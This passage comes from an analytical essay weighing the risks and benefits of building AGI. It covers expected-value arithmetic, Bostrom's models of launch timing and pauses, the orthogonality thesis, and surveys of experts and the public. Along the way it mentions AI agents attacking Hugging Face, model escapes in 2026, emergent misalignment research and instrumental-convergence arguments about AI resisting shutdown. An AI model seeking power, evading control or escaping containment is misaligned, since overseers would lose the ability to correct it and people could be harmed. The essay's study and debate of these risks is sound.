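| 9 times as bad | 10 percent |
| 99 times as bad | 1 percent |
| 999 times as bad | 0.1 percent |

If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as success would be good, and its risk is 5 percent, the expected value is 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5. Going ahead is then a good bet, but it still has a 1 in 20 chance of ending in catastrophe. Benefit is certain only if that risk is zero, however bad the catastrophe would be.

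Taking a bet now can be better than never taking it but worse than waiting. If a year of safety research would cut that 5 percent risk to 4 percent, the expected value would rise to 0.96 − 0.36 = 0.6. Waiting would then be the better choice unless the delay caused a loss greater than a tenth of the value of success.

### The record of past technology

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is probably the best-known defender of the view that AI will benefit humanity because earlier technologies have. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he argues that AI could improve everything people care about, and that people have panicked about one new technology after another. He calls the idea that AI might decide to kill people a "superstitious handwave", arguing that AI is code that people own and control.

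The record he relies on is impressive. In 1800 roughly four in ten children died before age five, compared with fewer than one in 25 today. That decline required better farming, sanitation and medicine.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson reply in *Power and Progress* (2023) that such gains have often taken a long time to reach ordinary people. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per British worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12 percent. Sixty years is longer than most working lives, so many workers gained little from the early Industrial Revolution. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers did better later because they gained political power and because new technologies created new work for them.

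Their history is good evidence that the gains don't arrive automatically, but it doesn't show that technology fails to benefit people in the end. The descendants of those British workers became far richer. A catastrophe that killed everyone would be different, because it would leave no descendants to benefit.

Past success is weak evidence about that kind of risk. In *Economic Transformations* (2005), Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar list 24 technologies that transformed whole economies, beginning with the domestication of plants. None of them destroyed humanity. A simple statistical rule devised by Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance of a first failure after *n* successes at 1/(*n* + 2). For a 25th technology, that is 1 in 26, or about 4 percent.

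This isn't a serious estimate of the risk from AGI, because it treats AGI as one more technology of the same kind. The count is also biased, since nobody would be alive to make it if one of the 24 had ended in extinction. But even this method, which takes the good record at face value, does not produce certainty.

Nuclear weapons are a better comparison than the steam engine. People have avoided nuclear war for eight decades, but President Kennedy reportedly thought the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis was between one in three and even. Unlike AI agents, nuclear weapons do not pursue goals. Andreessen's argument depends on people staying in control of AI, which became harder to assume after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

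### Whether greater intelligence brings better values

Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill in finding ways to achieve goals, so a machine could be brilliant at making paperclips and care about nothing else. He therefore rejected the view, held by some people, that a superintelligence would be kind because it would be wise.

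The thesis concerns what is possible and doesn't imply that bad values are likely, so people who cite it as proof of doom are overreaching. But if it is true, nobody can infer good values from intelligence alone.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that arguments for AI risk rely on two different meanings of "intelligence". In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022), they accept that a system could have terrible goals if its intelligence were only skill at achieving them. But they argue that the system people fear would have general intelligence, as humans do, and could ask whether its goals were worth pursuing. They think the case for catastrophe fails if it needs both kinds of intelligence at once.

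A general intelligence could question its goals, but it might still keep them because it would judge them by whatever it already cared about. Similarly, a person can find no mistake in an argument for vegetarianism and still eat meat.

A moral realist, who thinks there are moral truths independent of anyone's opinion, might expect a superintelligence to discover them. This guarantees a good outcome only if the truths exist, the system finds them and acts on them, and they favour people. If each of these four conditions has a 90 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is about two in three. The last condition is easy to overlook, but a machine that concluded it should maximise happiness might replace people with happier beings that needed less energy.

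Intelligent people do not necessarily benefit humanity. Eight of the 15 men who met at Wannsee in January 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews had doctorates.

There is also some evidence from AI itself. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. When then asked a set of unrelated questions, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model almost never did. A small amount of training changed the model's apparent values far more than its abilities.

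The same experiment gives some reason for hope. If one bad habit can spread through a model's behaviour, a good one might too, which would make it easier to train a model that behaves well in situations nobody anticipated. But this would depend on how well developers trained the model, and they can make mistakes.

Bad values would also matter less if a system had no reason to seek power. Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that a system usually would have such a reason, because resources and protection from being switched off are useful for almost any goal. This idea is called instrumental convergence. Amodei is sceptical of it in *The Adolescence of Technology* because, in his experience, clean-sounding theories about AI systems often turn out to be wrong. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replies in *Full speed ahead!* that if Amodei's experience shows where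 the theory fails, Amodei should explain which step is wrong.

Häggström has a point, but a long chain of plausible steps often contains a bad one, so Amodei could be right without knowing which step is wrong. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), if the leading arguments that AI could cause human extinction were weak, poverty, global health and climate change would deserve relatively more attention. This could be a sensible way to set priorities, but weak arguments for catastrophe don't show that catastrophe is impossible.

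### Whether delay costs more lives than it saves

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen writes that slowing AI will cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and he calls such deaths "a form of murder". Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes a far more careful version of this argument. He writes that a world without superintelligence isn't safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day. He compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal.

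His simplest model estimates how many more years people can expect to live, counting only those alive now. He puts this at 40 years without superintelligence. With it, he assumes medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true when *x* is below about 97.1 percent.

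In the first row of the table above, each person gains 1,360 years of life from success and loses 40 in a catastrophe, so catastrophe is only 1/34 as bad as success is good. This result depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would cure ageing. If it raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe would be 33.3 percent, or 66.7 percent if life also became twice as good.

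A 97 percent risk passes the test because a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years. Bostrom doesn't recommend taking that bet. He notes that most people would refuse even a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, so in his later models, each extra year counts for somewhat less than the one before.

### How long to wait

The more useful question is when to launch. Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people keep dying of other causes. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times without discounting future years. The last column follows from the formula in the paper's appendix.

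| Yearly reduction in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% | Launch once risk falls to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 percent | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years | 69 percent |
| 10 percent | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19 percent |
| 50 percent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4 percent |
| 90 percent | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0 percent |

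If safety progress is slow, delaying AGI is pointless because people die while safety improves only slightly. If safety progress is very fast, a short delay is enough. The longest delays make sense when the risk is high and falls slowly but steadily.

The last column follows from the formula. The best time to launch is when the risk falls to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), where *m*₀ is the yearly chance of dying before launch, *m*₁ is the yearly chance after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. Bostrom turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant *m*₀ of 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year.

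That simplification makes short delays look much more harmful than they are. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 percent of everyone alive. Most people's deaths are decades away, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than the model assumes. With the actual death rate and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the best time to launch under the formula is when the risk has fallen to about 6 or 7 percent, instead of 19. Starting from a 20 percent risk, the wait would be roughly ten years instead of eight months.

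Other assumptions matter almost as much. When the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, the best wait is zero if people care equally about every year, but 29 years if they care 3 percent less about each year than the one before. If the risk doesn't fall at all, caring less about later years in this way changes the advice from launching now to never launching.

Bostrom's more detailed models divide the wait into the time before AGI exists and a pause between its creation and its full release. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI arrives, because researchers could then study the actual system and use it in their work. In these models, the best strategy is often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing AGI quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before full release.

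He adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its risk of killing everyone. A system with a 20 percent risk would pass three tests in a row about half the time, so passing a few would be little reassurance. The tests are better at exposing very dangerous systems.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about when to pause. In its benchmark scenario, a one-month pause at the start of the period of fastest progress reduces the cumulative hazard by 0.117, which would raise a 70 percent chance of survival to about 79 percent. Moving research computing into safety work during the pause increases the reduction to 0.255. Later pauses help less, and from about the sixteenth month they do harm, because the existing model is already dangerous and little of the danger is still to come.

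The two papers disagree mainly about how much a stronger model helps safety researchers and how dangerous it is to keep that model running. Bostrom's late pause is better if the model can do excellent safety research inside a secure laboratory, but an earlier pause is safer if the model might escape or be stolen. The escapes and weak security of 2026 favour pausing earlier, at least until developers can contain their systems more reliably.

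### Whose lives and whose choice

Häggström mainly objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whose importance Bostrom had spent much of his career defending. Bostrom says he is leaving them for later work, and cites his own 2003 finding that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the risk from AGI against other dangers to humanity as a whole. Suppose those dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of causing extinction each year, and that only humanity's survival matters. If AI risk falls by 10 percent a year, it is better to delay AGI until the risk is down to about 1 percent. Starting from 20 percent, that would take 29 years. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should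 accept more risk.

Bostrom points out that even among people alive today, those who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want an early launch than those who are young and comfortable. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore usually favour going faster. But a dying person's reason to accept the risk of an early launch doesn't necessarily justify imposing that risk on a healthy child.

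Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch a superintelligence. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1 percent chance of extinction in exchange for a very long life. Bostrom's surgery comparison leaves out that patients choose their own surgery, whereas a few executives could launch a superintelligence on behalf of 8 billion people.

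In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one critic expected people to use the paper to support acceleration in general, then retreat to its narrow assumptions when challenged. A defender replied that readers can learn from the paper without accepting its moral view as the whole truth, because that view could be one part of a more plausible one.

Bostrom's practical warnings about pauses are more convincing than his numbers. A pause could come too early and leave people unwilling to pause again. Work might move to less careful countries or to secret military projects. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, progress could be dangerously abrupt once it ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead, because it would end by itself when a rival caught up. But with leads of a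 few months, such a pause couldn't last the years that many of his own cases call for.

None of these models supports premise 10, because each of them starts from the assumption that building superintelligence might end in catastrophe.

### What researchers expect

The research group AI Impacts runs the best-known survey of AI researchers. Its fourth round took place in December 2024, and the results, summarised in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), came out in September 2026. On average, respondents gave an 18.3 percent chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023.

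The average is higher than the median because some researchers gave very high figures. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that a quarter of respondents put the chance at 1 percent or less and another quarter at 25 percent or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything, which is a fair description of the numbers. If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as success would be good, going ahead stops being worthwhile at exactly the median researcher's estimate.

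AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at leading venues in 2023, and about 10 percent replied. Worried researchers may have been more willing to take part. But 51 percent of the 1,489 people who answered some version of the question put the risk at 10 percent or more, so even if everyone else invited saw no risk, almost 4 percent of those invited would have put it that high. The sample probably includes too few people from the leading companies, because those companies publish less than they used to.

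The wording of the questions may also have pushed the answers up. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 round because he thought many questions were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Wording clearly made a difference elsewhere in the survey, where two similar questions produced answers 56 years apart. Researchers gave a median date of 2042 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation. This suggests the risk estimates can't be precise either.

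Many optimists also see a serious risk when the question is worded more neutrally. In 2022 AI Impacts asked researchers to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and its *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) reports that the median researcher put 5 percent on the worst. In the 2023 round, 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome.

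Smaller surveys from 2026 give a similar impression. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October. Of these, 48.5 percent expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 29 percent expected it to be bad. Each figure could easily be off by nine or ten percentage points because the sample was so small. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of surveyed researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. The two articles may describe the same survey, so they don't necessarily confirm each other.

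*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. If developers and governments carried on as usual, the experts thought 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic results by 2030. With practical safeguards, they thought only five did. But "catastrophic" included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is less than a tenth of 1 percent of world output, so these estimates are much less alarming than a 10 percent chance of extinction would be. They still suggest that experts expect precautions to help.

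### What the public expects

The American public is much less hopeful about AI than experts are. In the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 56 percent of 1,013 experts based in the United States expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of 5,410 U.S. adults.

Pew asked about the general effect on one country, while AI Impacts asked about the worst outcome for the whole world. An expert could answer "somewhat positive" to Pew and "10 percent" to AI Impacts without contradiction, because a 10 percent chance of catastrophe leaves a 90 percent chance of something better. The difference between the two surveys therefore doesn't show that experts changed their minds.

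In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, 53 percent considered it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 percent thought people would probably lose control of it, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). "Somewhat likely" could mean a 20 percent chance to one person and a 60 percent chance to another, so the result doesn't show that most Americans expect AI to destroy humanity.

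In the same poll, 85 percent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. But a person can find today's chatbots useful and still fear future AI, so the popularity of chatbots is weak evidence that people would consent to AGI.

### What developers say

Leading developers have become more open about the possibility of failure. In a July 2025 letter, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised everyone a "personal superintelligence" that would help them achieve their goals and be a better friend. Jackson (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg*, notes that the letter mentioned safety only briefly.

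Six months later, Amodei warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilization-scale damage unless people acted quickly and wisely, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. He still wanted to push ahead, which is why Häggström calls the essay accelerationist. But on 12 September 2026, in "We Must Pace the Frontier", he called for slower development. He also wanted independent outsiders to help evaluate models, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. Altman agreed that development should slow.

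The essay followed a week of public warnings. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and accused the companies of gambling with people's lives. The head of one of Anthropic's safety teams then put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent. In 2014, Christiano had seen little reason to treat AI as exceptional unless change was very rapid. He now saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

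Such estimates are hard to compare because they cover different periods and conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. A 10 percent risk over ten years is about 1 percent a year, while 70 percent over three years is about 33 percent a year. Because Williams's figure assumes inaction, it is also partly an argument for regulation.

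Irving's estimate comes from interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research conducted with current and former employees of AI companies. The organisers admit their sample isn't representative, because they used their own contacts and interviewed many people who work on safety, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. A company may benefit from making its product sound powerful, so these estimates are not independent evidence of danger, but they do show that people with a strong financial interest in AI's success don't consider it certain.

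Alexandr Wang of Meta was even more explicit in November, when he said he found it hard to imagine people controlling AI that improved itself without limits, or a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than humans in every field. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him saying that a good future is possible but probably requires the industry to leave its "default path". He thought it was lazy to assume that superintelligence was inevitable and that the only question was how to make it safe. He later wrote that Zuckerberg had called on every company to use most of its computing power to serve customers instead of pursuing self-improvement, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026).

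Wang did not say that Meta would stop. Common Dreams quotes the Berkeley statistician Will Fithian, who noticed the omission and proposed that companies immediately stop training new frontier models while governments negotiate an international deal that includes China. It also quotes a post by the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a critic who doesn't share Wang's fears. She says that superintelligence isn't coming at all, and that the danger lies in the people who control the software. If she is right, there is no risk of a rogue superintelligence, but most of the benefits that its supporters promise won't come either.
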